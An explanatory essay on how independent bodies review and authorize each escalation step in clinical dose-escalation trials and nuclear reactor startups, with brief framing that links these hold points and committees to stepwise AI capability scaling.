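# Who authorizes the next step: independent review between stages in clinical trials, reactor startups and AI scaling

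## Steps, holds and the bodies that stand between them

Drug trials start below the dose the company hopes to sell, and new nuclear reactors start below full power, because beginning at full strength would be too dangerous. Both then go up in stages. Between stages, someone reviews the results and someone, often a different person, decides whether the next stage may begin. Drug and nuclear regulators have decades of practice with these reviews. Companies that train and release increasingly capable AI models now face the same problem.

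An escalation step, or step, is a planned increase in dose, reactor power or AI capability that exposes people to a risk nobody has yet observed at that level. Raising a patient's dose of an approved drug within the approved range is not a step, because other patients have already taken that dose. A gating body is any person, committee or authority whose review comes between one step and the next. A sponsor is the company or institution that runs a clinical trial and usually pays for it. An operator is the organization licensed to run a reactor, called the "licensee" in US documents.

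### How a trial and a reactor go up

A dose-escalation trial is often a drug's first use in people. The sponsor enrols small groups called cohorts and gives each one a higher dose than the last. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, expects the sponsor to set out the plan in advance in a protocol, including the largest permitted jump between doses and an exposure limit that the trial may not exceed without a formal amendment. Within a cohort, one person normally receives the drug first, and staff watch that person for a set time before they dose the others. Staff do not dose the next cohort until reviewers have examined the previous cohort's results. The reviewers should also recheck earlier cohorts, because some harms appear late. For example, if a protocol requires 48 hours of safety data from each volunteer, a cohort's first review could take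 place before one of its volunteers falls ill on day seven.

Reactors also start up in stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, describes the usual order in *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). Crews first test the plant's systems with no fuel in the reactor, typically for nine months or more. They then load the fuel and bring the reactor to first criticality, the point at which the nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. After tests at low power, the operator raises power further, holding the reactor steady at levels called plateaus while a test team checks its behaviour and the radiation doses to workers and the public. Radioactive fission products build up as a reactor runs, so a construction fault is easier to repair if the crew finds it at low power than if they find it later.

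In both fields the evidence for a step comes from the level below it. Nobody has data at 75 percent power until the reactor gets there, so engineers extrapolate from 50 percent. NRC inspectors check that the operator has made that extrapolation, compared it with the plant's predicted performance, and judged it reasonable and prudent to go on to the next plateau. The comparison matters as much as the reading itself. If a result is within safe limits but far from the prediction, the engineers' model of the plant is wrong somewhere, and the case for the next step depends on that model.

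### Hold points

A hold point is a stage beyond which work may not continue until a named person or body consents. The *Corporate Statement of Quality Assurance Policy* of Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, a US operator whose plants included Calvert Cliffs, defines the hold points that inspectors plan for as those "beyond which work is not to proceed without the consent of the inspection organization". A welder who reaches such a point stops and waits, even if nothing has gone wrong.

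The inspection organization in that manual belongs to the company or works for it. Similarly, an NRC rule on packages for shipping radioactive material requires work to wait for the consent of the licensee's designated representative and bars people from inspecting their own work. The power plateaus of an American reactor startup are also internal hold points. NRC staff recommend them at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of full power for pressurized-water reactors, one of the two main American designs, and the operator designates the people who approve the results.

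In Canada, by contrast, the operator of a refurbished reactor needs approval from the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), at four points. According to CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart*, the operator needs it before loading fuel, before taking the reactor out of its guaranteed shutdown state, before exceeding 1 percent of full power and before exceeding 35 percent. A reactor "at a hold point" may therefore be waiting for approval from the operator's own staff or from a senior public official.

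Hold points differ from stopping rules. A stopping rule halts work when a defined bad event occurs. In trials with healthy volunteers, for instance, the European Medicines Agency expects the rules to cover a serious adverse reaction in a single participant. If no such event occurs, dosing continues. At a hold point, work has already stopped and needs a reviewer's approval to resume, so it stays stopped while the reviewer is undecided, on leave or waiting for laboratory results. Dose-escalation trials use both because a stopping rule covers only the harms its drafters thought to include.

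### The data package

Before reviewers consider consenting to the next step, they must have a set of results called the data package. For a dose-escalation trial, the European Medicines Agency wants the protocol to set the minimum number of "evaluable" participants, meaning people who have completed every planned visit up to the time of the decision. Data collection for the cohort should be complete. In some cases, some measurements of how the body handles the drug may arrive late, but safety data may not. Participants who drop out after receiving at least one dose still count in the relevant part of the review, so a sponsor cannot leave out a bad result because the volunteer left the trial.

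Deciding in advance what the package must contain also spares the reviewers from arguing about it when the clinic has already booked the next cohort and the last blood results are two days late.

Reactor operators prepare packages too. Ontario Power Generation, which runs the Darlington station in Canada, submits completion documents for each of the four hold points. CNSC staff also inspect the site themselves, so they do not depend wholly on what the operator submits. This gives them an advantage over a committee that meets a few times a year and reads what it receives.

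### Four questions for any gating body

The names of these bodies don't reliably show what they can do. A "safety review board" could be a panel that can stop a project or one that only writes memos about it. Readers can tell them apart by asking four questions.

- What data does it see? Many trials compare a drug with a placebo and keep the assignments secret. Unblinded data are results that show which participants received which, and some harms are invisible without them. A few heart attacks in a trial of older people may mean nothing, until it turns out that nearly all of them occurred among those taking the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) that a data monitoring committee is often the only group that sees such results while the trial runs.

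- Who appoints its members, and who pays them? The sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally appoints a data monitoring committee, and at Constellation Energy Nuclear Group the plant's general manager appoints the plant's review committee. This need not corrupt anyone. It does mean that the party under review chooses its reviewers, and may choose agreeable ones.

- Is its word advisory or binding? An advisory body recommends and another party decides. A binding body's refusal stops the step. If a data monitoring committee recommends ending a trial, the final decision is still the sponsor's. If the Canadian regulator withholds approval at 1 percent power, the reactor stays there.

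- What happens if it says no, or says nothing? An advisory "no" can disappear into a file, or it can set something off. At Constellation's plants, a disagreement between the review committee and the plant's general manager had to reach more senior people in writing within 24 hours, although the manager still resolved it. Silence needs a rule as well. At a hold point silence means stop, whereas under a procedure that goes ahead unless someone objects, a committee that never meets has in effect agreed.

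The documents that describe these bodies differ in legal force. FDA's guidance consists of recommendations. In July 2026, FDA still listed the 2024 text as a draft, not in effect, so the final version is still *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Compliance with the NRC's startup guide is also voluntary, and an operator may propose another way to satisfy the underlying regulations. Canada's hold points are based on conditions in the operating licence, so the operator has no such choice.

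### Independent of whom

Almost every gating body is described as "independent" in the paperwork, but the word can mean at least three things, and a reader needs to know which meaning a given document uses.

The weakest form of independence is independence from the people doing the work. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group defines an independent review as one by personnel without direct responsibility for the work under review, whether or not they belong to a separate unit. Such a reviewer may share an office and a boss with the person whose work she checks. Her review is still useful, because people who did not write a procedure find its missing steps more easily. An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health reasoned similarly in 1967, when it proposed formal committees to monitor trial data. As FDA recounts, the group thought that people closely involved in a trial might not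 be fully objective about its early results, so it recommended bringing in outside experts.

Under FDA's 2024 draft guidance, members of a data monitoring committee should have no ongoing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for the committee work itself. That exception is large but probably unavoidable, since somebody has to pay them. FDA also warns against reading the guidance too strictly. The researchers who know most about a disease have usually worked at some point with others who sponsor or run trials in it, and excluding all of them would leave the committee badly informed. No formula determines the right balance between independence and expertise.

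Independence from the government also matters wherever the state owns, funds or champions the project. FDA observes that government sponsors can face different conflicts of interest from those of industry, but it does not claim that they face none. The early data monitoring committees mostly oversaw trials sponsored by federal agencies, so the wish for outside reviewers does not depend on a profit motive. A nuclear regulator may take no instructions from any operator and still answer to a minister who has promised voters a working reactor. A company cannot create this independence by hiring better reviewers, because it depends on how the state appoints, funds and dismisses its own officials.

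### Example: a review at 50 percent power

In this invented case, a state-owned utility is bringing a new reactor up to power. Its rules call for an independent review at the 50 percent plateau, so it sends five engineers from another of its plants, none of whom has worked on this reactor. On the first morning they find that the test crew has been misreading a vibration sensor for a week.

The corrected reading is within limits but above the prediction. One of the five suggests staying at 50 percent for three more weeks to find out why. Each week of delay would cost the utility several million in lost sales, and the engineers' bonuses depend on its annual result. The energy minister, who appoints the utility's board, has announced that the reactor will reach full power before winter. The five vote to raise power to 75 percent.

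Nobody in this story behaved badly. The reviewers were independent of the work, which helped them find the sensor error. That independence didn't help them decide whether to wait, because they and everyone above them stood to lose by waiting. Replacing the five with outside consultants would remove the bonuses from the decision, but if the consultants' next contract came from the ministry, the minister's deadline would still influence them.

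### The four bodies

Independence and power vary separately. The quality department at Constellation Energy Nuclear Group could suspend unsatisfactory work, although its head reported to the company's chief nuclear officer. Data monitoring committees consist of outsiders, and they can only recommend. Four kinds of body do most of the gating in the two fields. (Constellation also had a company-level board, with no more than a minority of members from the plant, which advised the chief nuclear officer.)

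| Body | Field | Members | Data seen | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review committee | Dose-escalation trials | Varies by trial; commonly the investigator and the sponsor's physicians | Results of the latest cohort and all earlier ones | Decides on the next dose, within limits set by the protocol |
| Data monitoring committee | Larger comparative trials | Outside clinicians and a statistician, usually appointed by the sponsor | Unblinded results while the trial runs | Advisory; the sponsor decides |
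| Plant operations review committee | Reactors | Plant staff, appointed by the plant manager | Proposed tests, procedures and modifications; reports of safety events | Advisory; the plant manager decides |
| Nuclear regulator | Reactors | Public officials and inspectors | The operator's submissions and the regulator's own inspections | Binding where the licence sets a regulatory hold point |

Developers, meaning the companies that train the most advanced AI models, also move in steps, to more capable models and wider release. The same questions apply to whoever reviews the test results between steps: what the reviewers see, who chose them, and whether the developer needs their consent to take the next step.

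## Safety review committees in dose-escalation trials

The safety review committee (SRC), which makes the dose-by-dose decisions in an escalation trial, consists mostly of people who run the trial or work for the sponsor. Sponsors also call it a safety monitoring committee, a safety evaluation committee or a trial management group.

### One decision, step by step

HORNBILL is a trial of a Boehringer Ingelheim eye drug in people whose diabetes has cut off the blood supply to part of the retina. Chong, Nguyen and colleagues published the protocol, *HORNBILL* (2022), while the trial was still running. In the first part, cohorts of three, three and six people receive a single injection into one eye, at doses of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 milligrams respectively. The safety review committee meets after each cohort.

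1. The cohort completes its observation period. In HORNBILL this lasts at least seven days after the injection. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a protocol may let the committee take longer if unexpected results appear. A sponsor that wants a shorter review must submit a substantial amendment, which is a formal change to the protocol that needs the regulator's approval.

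2. Staff clean the data. They compare the trial database with the clinic's own notes, chase missing results and correct errors. The agency expects the sponsor to document these quality checks.

3. The sponsor or the clinic circulates the data package. In LILACS, a trial of an immune drug in heart patients, the reviewers receive adverse events, blood results, heart tracings and clinical records, according to its protocol, *Low-dose interleukin-2 in patients with stable ischaemic heart disease*. Where possible they also receive drug levels in the blood and measurements of what the drug does in the body.

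4. The committee meets and applies the protocol's stopping rules. In HORNBILL it must also consult a statistical model that estimates the risk of overdose at the next dose, and it may go up only if that risk stays within a preset limit.

5. The committee signs a decision. It can escalate to the next dose, repeat the same dose in new participants, reduce to a lower or intermediate dose, or stop. The European Medicines Agency expects written conclusions before the trial moves on, so a phone call from the sponsor to the clinic is not enough.

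### Who sits on the committee and who can refuse

The core members are usually the investigator, the physician in charge of the trial at the clinic, and the sponsor's own physician. A pharmacologist, who interprets the drug levels, and a statistician often join them. HORNBILL's committee has the coordinating investigator, some of the other investigators, members of Boehringer Ingelheim's trial team and two outside experts in eye disease. Chong and colleagues describe those two experts as independent of the company's trial or project team. This is the weak sense of independence, which doesn't rule out other ties to the company.

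Some committees have no outsiders. *CAR T cells with dual targeting of CD19 and CD22* reports a trial of modified immune cells in children and young adults with leukaemia, in which the committee consisted of the principal investigators and sponsor staff.

It is harder to find out who prevails in a disagreement. Chong and colleagues write in one passage that the HORNBILL committee makes a "joint decision" on the next dose, and in another that it makes a "recommendation". The difference matters because whoever receives a recommendation may reject it, but the published protocol names no such person. It also mentions no casting vote or veto, and refers readers to a separate charter for the committee's procedures.

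If the investigator and the sponsor decide jointly, each has a veto in practice. The investigator's staff give the injections and the sponsor supplies the drug, so neither can raise the dose alone. A majority vote weakens these vetoes, particularly if the chair works for the sponsor and has the casting vote. A charter can remove the problem by stating that the dose does not go up after a tied vote.

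### Whether the members are blinded

In the first part of HORNBILL, nobody is blinded because every participant receives the drug. In the second part, some participants receive a sham injection. The clinic staff do not know who received the drug, but the sponsor's staff do, including its statistician and drug-level specialists. The committee includes both clinic and sponsor staff, so the sponsor's members may know more about a patient than the physicians who examined that patient.

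In the LILACS trial, everyone in the reviewing group is blinded except one statistician, who presents the results in aggregate so that the others cannot work out the treatment assignments. This protects the trial from bias, but an average can hide a bad result in one participant.

Blinding is also easy to break in a cohort of eight. People on placebo have no drug in their blood, so anyone who sees drug levels next to participant numbers knows the assignments. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization's *Submission of comments on 'Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks'* (2017) asked the European Medicines Agency to specify whether some sponsor staff could see the assignments between cohorts. The agency's final text left this mostly to the protocol, but it expects an investigator to be able to learn a participant's assignment in an emergency, without involving the sponsor,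 if the participant's treatment depends on it.

### What the European Medicines Agency expects

The agency published its first guideline on these trials in 2007 and revised it in 2017, partly because a healthy volunteer died in the 2016 trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in France. Van Bortel, Sourgens and colleagues (2018), in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, report a German regulator's explanation that the revised text is not mandatory, but that sponsors must give a full scientific justification for any alternative. So in practice, a sponsor can depart from it only by persuading the regulator that assesses the application.

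For trials in healthy volunteers, the agency's minimum stopping rules require dosing to stop after one serious adverse reaction, or after two severe reactions in the same cohort, even if those two affect different organs. A serious event is one with a grave outcome, such as death or a hospital stay, while "severe" describes intensity, so a severe headache need not be serious. Both rules apply to reactions "at least possibly" related to the drug. HORNBILL, which enrols patients, uses similar thresholds but requires a confirmed causal link. Early trials rarely produce proof of cause, so its committee has more room to continue dosing.

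Each stopping rule must also specify whether the stop is final or temporary. After a temporary stop, the trial may restart without an amendment only if the review's conclusion falls fully within conditions set in advance. The sponsor may not repeat a dose that triggered a stopping rule for escalation. Any further cohort the protocol allows must receive a lower or intermediate dose.

Exposure is the amount of drug that reaches the blood. The committee must compare the protocol's exposure limit with the highest exposure in any one person, because the average could look safe while one volunteer is far above the limit. The industry body objected that this was "very restrictive" and that a single outlier could halt a study. It proposed using the cohort's 90th percentile when deciding on the next cohort. The agency kept the individual maximum. According to Taylor (2017), in *European Regulatory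 Roundup*, it adopted the guideline over objections from the drug company Merck and the trade group EFPIA, which complained that the draft went beyond existing international guidelines.

The agency is less strict about responsibility and does not specify who must make the decision. The protocol must define what the sponsor and the investigator are each responsible for, and must set out the committee's composition, its exact remit, and each member's role and relation to the sponsor. A reader of the protocol should therefore be able to see who makes the decision, even if it is the sponsor.

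The agency asks sponsors only to consider including independent experts who are "(at least) external to the study". A sponsor can decide against including them, or appoint one of its own employees from another project, who would be external to the study.

### The regulator's part

Before the first dose, the regulator reviews the protocol and its limits, including the starting dose and the maximum number of cohorts. After approval, the committee can move the trial from one dose to the next without asking the regulator again, as long as it stays within those limits.

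The sponsor normally needs approval for a substantial amendment to use doses that the protocol's criteria don't cover, or to restart after a stop on terms not set out in the protocol. It must also report suspected unexpected serious reactions to the regulator and the ethics committee. Investigators and participants must hear of an emerging safety problem before the next planned dose.

This arrangement gives sponsors a reason to write broad protocols. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) asked for flexible wording so that companies could adjust doses without an amendment. Many early trials now combine single doses, repeated doses and tests with food in one protocol. The British Pharmacological Society warned in its comments that, for studies with five such parts, approval "starts to become a blank cheque from the Regulator and Ethics Committee". The European draft had raised the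 idea of sending regulators an interim report between parts. BIO argued that such a report need not be an amendment, and the provision does not appear in the adopted text.

There is a reasonable case for the broad protocol. At the conference that Van Bortel and colleagues describe, a clinical pharmacologist argued that flexible trials with fixed outer limits, overseen by a safety review committee, are safer as well as faster and cheaper. If every small change needed an amendment, a committee might hesitate to choose a cautious intermediate dose. The argument depends on tight outer limits, which the regulator can check only once, before any human data exist.

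In the United States, the regulator's main tool for stopping a trial is the clinical hold, an FDA order to a sponsor to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is running. A sponsor may start a first trial without explicit approval 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a hold. Once the trial is running, the FDA does not normally sign off on each dose increase. If the agency imposes a hold, the sponsor cannot resume until the agency gives permission.

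### What TGN1412 changed

The most important failure of review in this field came in the trial of TGN1412, before any safety review committee had a decision to make. TGN1412 was an antibody meant to stimulate immune cells called regulatory T cells. The German company TeGenero sponsored the trial, and the contract research company Parexel ran it at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The first cohort had eight healthy volunteers, six on the drug and two on placebo.

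On 13 March 2006, staff gave the first infusion of the drug at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00. Symptoms began within one to two hours of infusion. By midnight all six volunteers who had received the drug needed intensive care, because their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins, a reaction called a cytokine storm. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), suspended the trial the next day.

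Two outside bodies had reviewed the plan, and the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs what they asked. The MHRA's medical assessor did not query the use of healthy volunteers, the short gaps between their doses, or the delay before the results of immune tests would arrive. The ethics committee, which reviews trials on behalf of participants, asked how the payment to volunteers had been calculated and whether staff would screen for tuberculosis, but not why eight people would receive infusions within two hours.

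The ethics committee asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three, only one of which dealt directly with the trial's design. That opinion rated the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but did not rule one out, and it was written on the letterhead of TeGenero, the trial's sponsor.

The health secretary appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. Its final report, published in December 2006, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) lists the main ones: staff should dose volunteers one after another, with time to observe each; sponsors should calculate starting doses more cautiously; and regulators should get outside expert advice on applications for higher-risk drugs, through a new advisory group to the Commission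 on Human Medicines or a similar body.

The group also found that the animal studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although they met the regulations. Monkeys had received 500 times the human dose without a cytokine storm. An outside immunologist might have doubted the monkey results, but an assessor who only checked the application against the rules would have found nothing wrong. Lawyers for the volunteers thought the inquiry had not done enough to find out what went wrong, and one called the report "the latest in a series of whitewashes".

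Under the UK government's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, in effect since 28 April 2026, the regulator and the ethics committee may still consult the Clinical Trials Biologicals and Vaccines Expert Advisory Group before they decide on an application. The criteria for consultation include whether a drug acts through the immune system by a new or poorly understood mechanism, and whether animal models are unlikely to predict its effects. TGN1412 would meet both criteria. The sponsor must justify, among other things, the use of healthy volunteers, the dose increases and the time between doses to individual participants. Consultation can add up to 90 days to the decision.

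These changes strengthened review before the first dose. The expert group advises the authorities on the application, while the trial's own committee still makes the decisions between cohorts. Extra review at the application stage is right for a drug like TGN1412, which caused harm in the first hour of the first cohort, but it helps less with a drug whose harm appears only at the fifth dose.

### Example: a cohort with no clear answer

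In this invented trial, healthy volunteers receive single doses of a new drug. Cohorts at 10, 20 and 40 milligrams have passed without trouble. In the fourth cohort, six people receive 80 milligrams of the drug and two receive placebo. The next planned dose is 160 milligrams, and the protocol also allows any intermediate dose.

Dosing stops after one serious reaction, or after two severe reactions in the same cohort, if they are at least possibly related to the drug. No individual's exposure may exceed 2,400 units.

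After the observation period, the blinded committee learns that three of the eight participants had headaches. The clinic graded one headache as severe and two as moderate. None was serious. The six people on the drug had exposures of 900, 980, 1,050, 1,100, 1,170 and 1,700 units, an average of 1,150. The average at 40 milligrams was 500 units.

Neither stopping rule has been met and no participant has exceeded the limit. The sponsor's physician proposes 160 milligrams, as planned. The pharmacologist disagrees because average exposure rose 2.3-fold when the dose doubled from 40 to 80 milligrams. If that pattern continues, exposure would rise roughly 2.3-fold again at 160 milligrams.

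| Next dose | Average exposure | 90th percentile | Highest individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mg (repeat) | 1,150 | 1,440 | 1,700 |
| 100 mg | 1,500 | 1,880 | 2,220 |
| 120 mg | 1,870 | 2,340 | 2,770 |
| 160 mg | 2,650 | 3,300 | 3,910 |

The planned dose fails by every measure. A dose of 120 milligrams passes on the average and on the 90th percentile that industry proposed, but fails on the highest individual value. Under the European approach, the committee can go no higher than about 100 milligrams.

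The headaches are harder to judge. Suppose the drug did not cause them and three of the eight participants would have had a headache anyway. In 20 of the 56 ways to pick three people out of eight, all three are on the drug. So even if the committee unblinded the cohort and found every headache in the drug group, chance alone would produce that result about 36 percent of the time. Two people on placebo are too few for a useful comparison. The Royal Statistical Society noted more generally that unequal allocation affects how efficiently reviewers can assess a dose before escalation, and asked sponsors to discuss such limitations in the protocol.

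The statistician then notices in the nurses' notes that one volunteer, whose headache was recorded as moderate, spent the afternoon in bed and missed two meals. The protocol defines a severe reaction as one that prevents normal daily activity. If the headache was severe, the second stopping rule applies, so dosing stops at once, the committee cannot repeat 80 milligrams, and the sponsor may need an amendment before it can restart.

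The committee includes the investigator who graded the headache and the sponsor's physician, whose company would bear the cost of a stop. It should not choose a dose that day, but should ask a physician who did not grade the headache originally to grade it again from the notes. If the grade is still moderate, 100 milligrams is a defensible next dose, starting with one person on the drug and one on placebo. If the grade changes to severe, the committee should follow the existing rule.

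### Whether to add independent members

The main arguments against outside reviewers in early trials concern knowledge and speed. The people who designed the drug know its animal data, and the investigator has seen the volunteers. Early trials also change as they run. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports the industry's replies to the FDA's 2024 draft guidance. The trade group PhRMA argued that because early trials are often exploratory, the sponsor's team must have access to the data throughout, so an independent statistician between the sponsor and the committee may not be necessary.

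PhRMA also said that few people are qualified to serve, and asked for flexibility on conflicts of interest. Samsung Bioepis raised a similar concern about rare diseases, where there are few experts and the draft would exclude those with strong views on the treatment. It suggested that disclosing prior involvement could partly replace excluding people.

Sponsors do need to see trial results, but that is no reason to withhold the results from an outside reviewer. It does weaken the case for an elaborate firewall, which protects little if the sponsor's team already knows the treatment assignments. The shortage of experts makes it hard to staff a full committee of outsiders for every small trial, but it is a weaker objection to using a single outside physician.

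The case for including outsiders on the committee starts with the money and time needed to repeat a cohort. The sponsor has to pay for more volunteers and more weeks in the clinic, which can influence even honest committee members. In the invented cohort, the people deciding whether a headache was moderate or severe were also those with the most to lose from a "severe" rating.

Published trials show that outside review is workable at this stage. *Repair of acute respiratory distress syndrome by stromal cell administration (REALIST)* describes a trial of a cell therapy for severe lung failure in which an independent committee makes recommendations on dose escalation. LILACS leaves each increase to the trial's own group but sends the unblinded data to an independent committee when escalation is complete. In the leukaemia trial, the trial's own team monitored escalation, and a separate committee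 of two independent physicians and a statistician was to convene whenever any safety stopping criterion was met.

This last arrangement uses scarce experts sparingly. Its weakness is that the insiders judge whether a criterion has been met. If they graded a reaction just below the threshold, the independent physicians would never review it.

Outcome data are unlikely to settle whether safety review committees should include outsiders. A speaker at a 2017 conference, who called for independent expert review of data, reported 12 deaths in early-phase trials worldwide over 50 years, of which five were possibly related to the drug, or about one death per 500,000 participants. With so few deaths, no study could show whether trials are less likely to have one when their committees include outsiders. Nonfatal injuries are more common, but the Royal Statistical Society had to ask regulators to set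 up a way for companies to share data on them.

A standing outside committee to review every dose increase would be slow and hard to staff. One outside physician could instead receive every data package, along with the clinic's notes on any reaction graded one level below a stopping rule. If that physician objected in writing, the dose increase would wait until a senior physician at the sponsor who has no role in the trial had replied in writing.

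## Data monitoring committees in larger trials

Once a sponsor has settled on a dose, it usually tests the drug in hundreds or thousands of people against a placebo or an existing treatment. The dose no longer rises from cohort to cohort, so a safety review committee has no next dose to approve. But more people take the drug, and for longer, which brings out harms that the early trials were too small to detect. If a drug causes a stroke in one person in 1,000, early trials that gave it to 60 people had about a 94 percent chance of causing no strokes. A trial that gives it to 5,000 people should cause about five, hidden among the strokes that would have happened anyway.

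To find those five, someone has to compare the people on the drug with the people on placebo while the trial is still running. This is the main job of a data monitoring committee (DMC), a group outside the trial team that reviews the accumulating results and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. Many trials call it a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB).

### Why the sponsor should not see the comparison

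The sponsor already receives reports of individual injuries, and for some kinds of injury those reports are enough. Agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of white blood cells, is so often caused by drugs that a physician can suspect the drug from a single case. But only a comparison of the two groups can link heart attacks in people with diabetes to the drug.

FDA explains in its 2006 guidance why the sponsor should not make this comparison itself. Large trials last for years, and circumstances outside them can change in that time. Suppose a rival company publishes its results, and the sponsor of a running trial wants to respond by counting heart attacks as well as deaths in its main result. This is an ordinary scientific decision if the sponsor has not seen the comparison. But if it knows that the drug is preventing heart attacks and not deaths, the change looks like cheating, and nobody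 outside could tell whether it is. Nor could anybody measure the bias or correct for it afterwards.

FDA notes that an employee who knows the interim results may also reveal them without telling anyone, through facial expression or body language. Physicians who sense that the drug is failing may stop enrolling patients or enrol different kinds of patients. A commercial sponsor that knows its interim results may face securities problems that it would avoid by not knowing them.

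Sponsors still ask to see interim results, often for practical reasons such as deciding whether to build a factory. FDA advises against this but doesn't forbid it. A sponsor with a compelling need should first discuss the request with the agency, then send the committee written yes-or-no questions and share the answers only with the few employees who need them. Those employees should then take no part in managing the trial.

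### Which trials have one

US rules require a DMC only for emergency research that enrols people too ill to consent. The regulation that allows such research, 21 CFR 50.24, requires, among other conditions, that the study have an independent DMC and that the sponsor disclose the plans and risks to the communities concerned before the study starts. Under FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011, updated 2013), the sponsor may set up a new committee or use an existing one.

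For all other trials, FDA only recommends. Under its 2006 guidance, a sponsor should consider a committee for:

- trials in which an interim result might make it unethical to carry on
- treatments with a known or suspected serious risk, or an invasive procedure
- fragile participants, such as children, pregnant women or people who are terminally ill
- participants who are already at high risk of death or serious illness
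- large, long trials at many sites.

A short trial of a headache tablet doesn't need one, because it would probably finish before the committee could meet.

It is uncertain how many trials have a committee. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, gives figures of 29 percent for protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003, and about 40 percent for trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry. The figures come from different countries and different kinds of record, so they do not show a rise over time. The registry's question about committees is also optional, so some sponsors may have skipped it.

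### The charter

A committee works under a charter, a written set of rules that should be in place before anyone analyses unblinded data, and ideally before the first participant enrols. As with a trial protocol, the charter is written in advance because people could otherwise suspect the committee's members of choosing procedures that suited them after seeing the results.

A charter normally covers how often the committee meets, who may attend which part of a meeting, what data it will receive and from whom, how many members make a quorum, how the sponsor will check for conflicts of interest, and the criteria for stopping early. In its 2024 draft, FDA adds procedures for removing a member or disbanding the committee, and wants the sponsor to tell the agency the reasons if either happens. This is useful because a sponsor could otherwise avoid having to overrule the committee by quietly dismissing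 an inconvenient member.

Either the sponsor or the data monitoring committee may draft the committee's charter, and the other must agree to it. FDA may ask to see the charter before the trial begins, and then usually reviews it along with the protocol.

Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, checked 13 charters from publicly and commercially sponsored trials against criteria that the DAMOCLES research group set out in 2005. The charters broadly met the criteria, although some matters needed more attention. The sample was small and limited to charters the researchers could get, and sponsors with poor charters may have been less willing to share them. The finding also concerns only the documents, and a committee may not follow a good charter in practice.

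### Who sits on it

The FDA considers three members enough for some trials. Most committees consist of physicians who know the disease and at least one statistician who can analyse interim results. Committees for unusually risky trials may also include an ethicist. Some committees include a person with the disease or a close relative, but generally not a trial participant, because a participant who knew the interim results might stop taking the treatment.

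*HALT-IT*, the protocol of a trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding in the digestive tract, names the members of a typical committee: two clinical experts, two statisticians and one expert in running trials. They come from two Canadian universities, Oxford, a medical college in India and a British company. The committee advises a steering committee, which manages the trial.

That last arrangement is common and can mislead a reader, because a steering committee usually includes sponsor representatives. A DMC that reports to one may still be reporting partly to the sponsor.

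The conflict-of-interest rules deal with several kinds of tie:

- Money. The 2006 guidance, like the 2024 draft, advises against ongoing financial ties to a commercial sponsor beyond the committee fee.
- Work on the trial. An investigator who knew the early results might recruit or examine patients differently, so investigators in the trial should not serve.
- Opinions. Someone who has argued in public for years that a treatment works may find it hard to read the figures fairly. FDA calls this an "intellectual" conflict.
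- Other committees. A member may also serve on the DMC of a competing product. FDA asks sponsors to identify and disclose this, but does not say that it rules a person out.

### The statistician and the meeting

Someone other than the committee's voting statistician has to unblind the data, produce the tables and explain them to the committee. Traditionally the trial's own statistician did this, because nobody knew the trial better, and FDA acknowledged in 2006 that the arrangement had mostly worked well. But when the trial's managers discuss changing the design, their statistician is the only person in the room who knows which change would favour the drug. She can't forget what she knows, and the others may infer something if she stays silent.

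So FDA prefers an outside statistician who takes no part in such discussions. But an outsider may not notice that one clinic always reports its deaths late. An outsider hired by the sponsor may also feel some of the pressures an employee feels.

A committee meeting usually has an open session and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor, investigators and sometimes FDA staff discuss matters that don't reveal which group is doing better, such as how fast people are joining, how many have dropped out and whether the data are up to date. The sponsor can also share news from other trials. Only the committee members and the presenting statistician attend the closed session, where they review the results by group.

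The FDA recommends that the committee know which group received the drug. The committee has to weigh benefit against harm, and these require different amounts of proof. It may need less evidence to stop a trial because the drug seems to be killing people than to stop one because the drug seems to be saving them. If it doesn't know which group is which, it can't apply the right standard. Some people argue that members would judge more objectively if the tables were labelled only "A" and "B". The usual compromise is to print the tables with codes, in case a copy is lost, and send the key separately.

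The minutes are divided the same way. The committee keeps the closed part, which includes its discussion of the comparison, to itself until the trial ends. The sponsor gets a short written report after each meeting. If nothing needs to change, one sentence recommending that the study continue as designed is enough. If the committee usually wrote one line and this time wrote three pages, the sponsor would learn that something was going on.

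### What the committee can and cannot do

FDA's 2006 guidance describes the committee as advisory "in almost all cases", and adds that FDA itself "will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make". The committee may recommend that the trial:

- continue as designed, which is the most frequent recommendation
- continue with changes, such as a lower dose, stricter entry criteria or a new warning in the consent form
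- suspend enrolment or treatment until somebody resolves an uncertainty
- stop.

Enrolment normally continues through a committee meeting, so the meeting is not a hold point. If a trial enrols 300 people a month and the committee meets every six months, 1,800 people join between meetings, half of them on the drug. For short trials with important safety concerns, FDA mentions an alternative in which the sponsor builds in pauses and the committee reviews the data before the next group enrols. Such pauses would make a DMC much more like the committees that control dose escalation.

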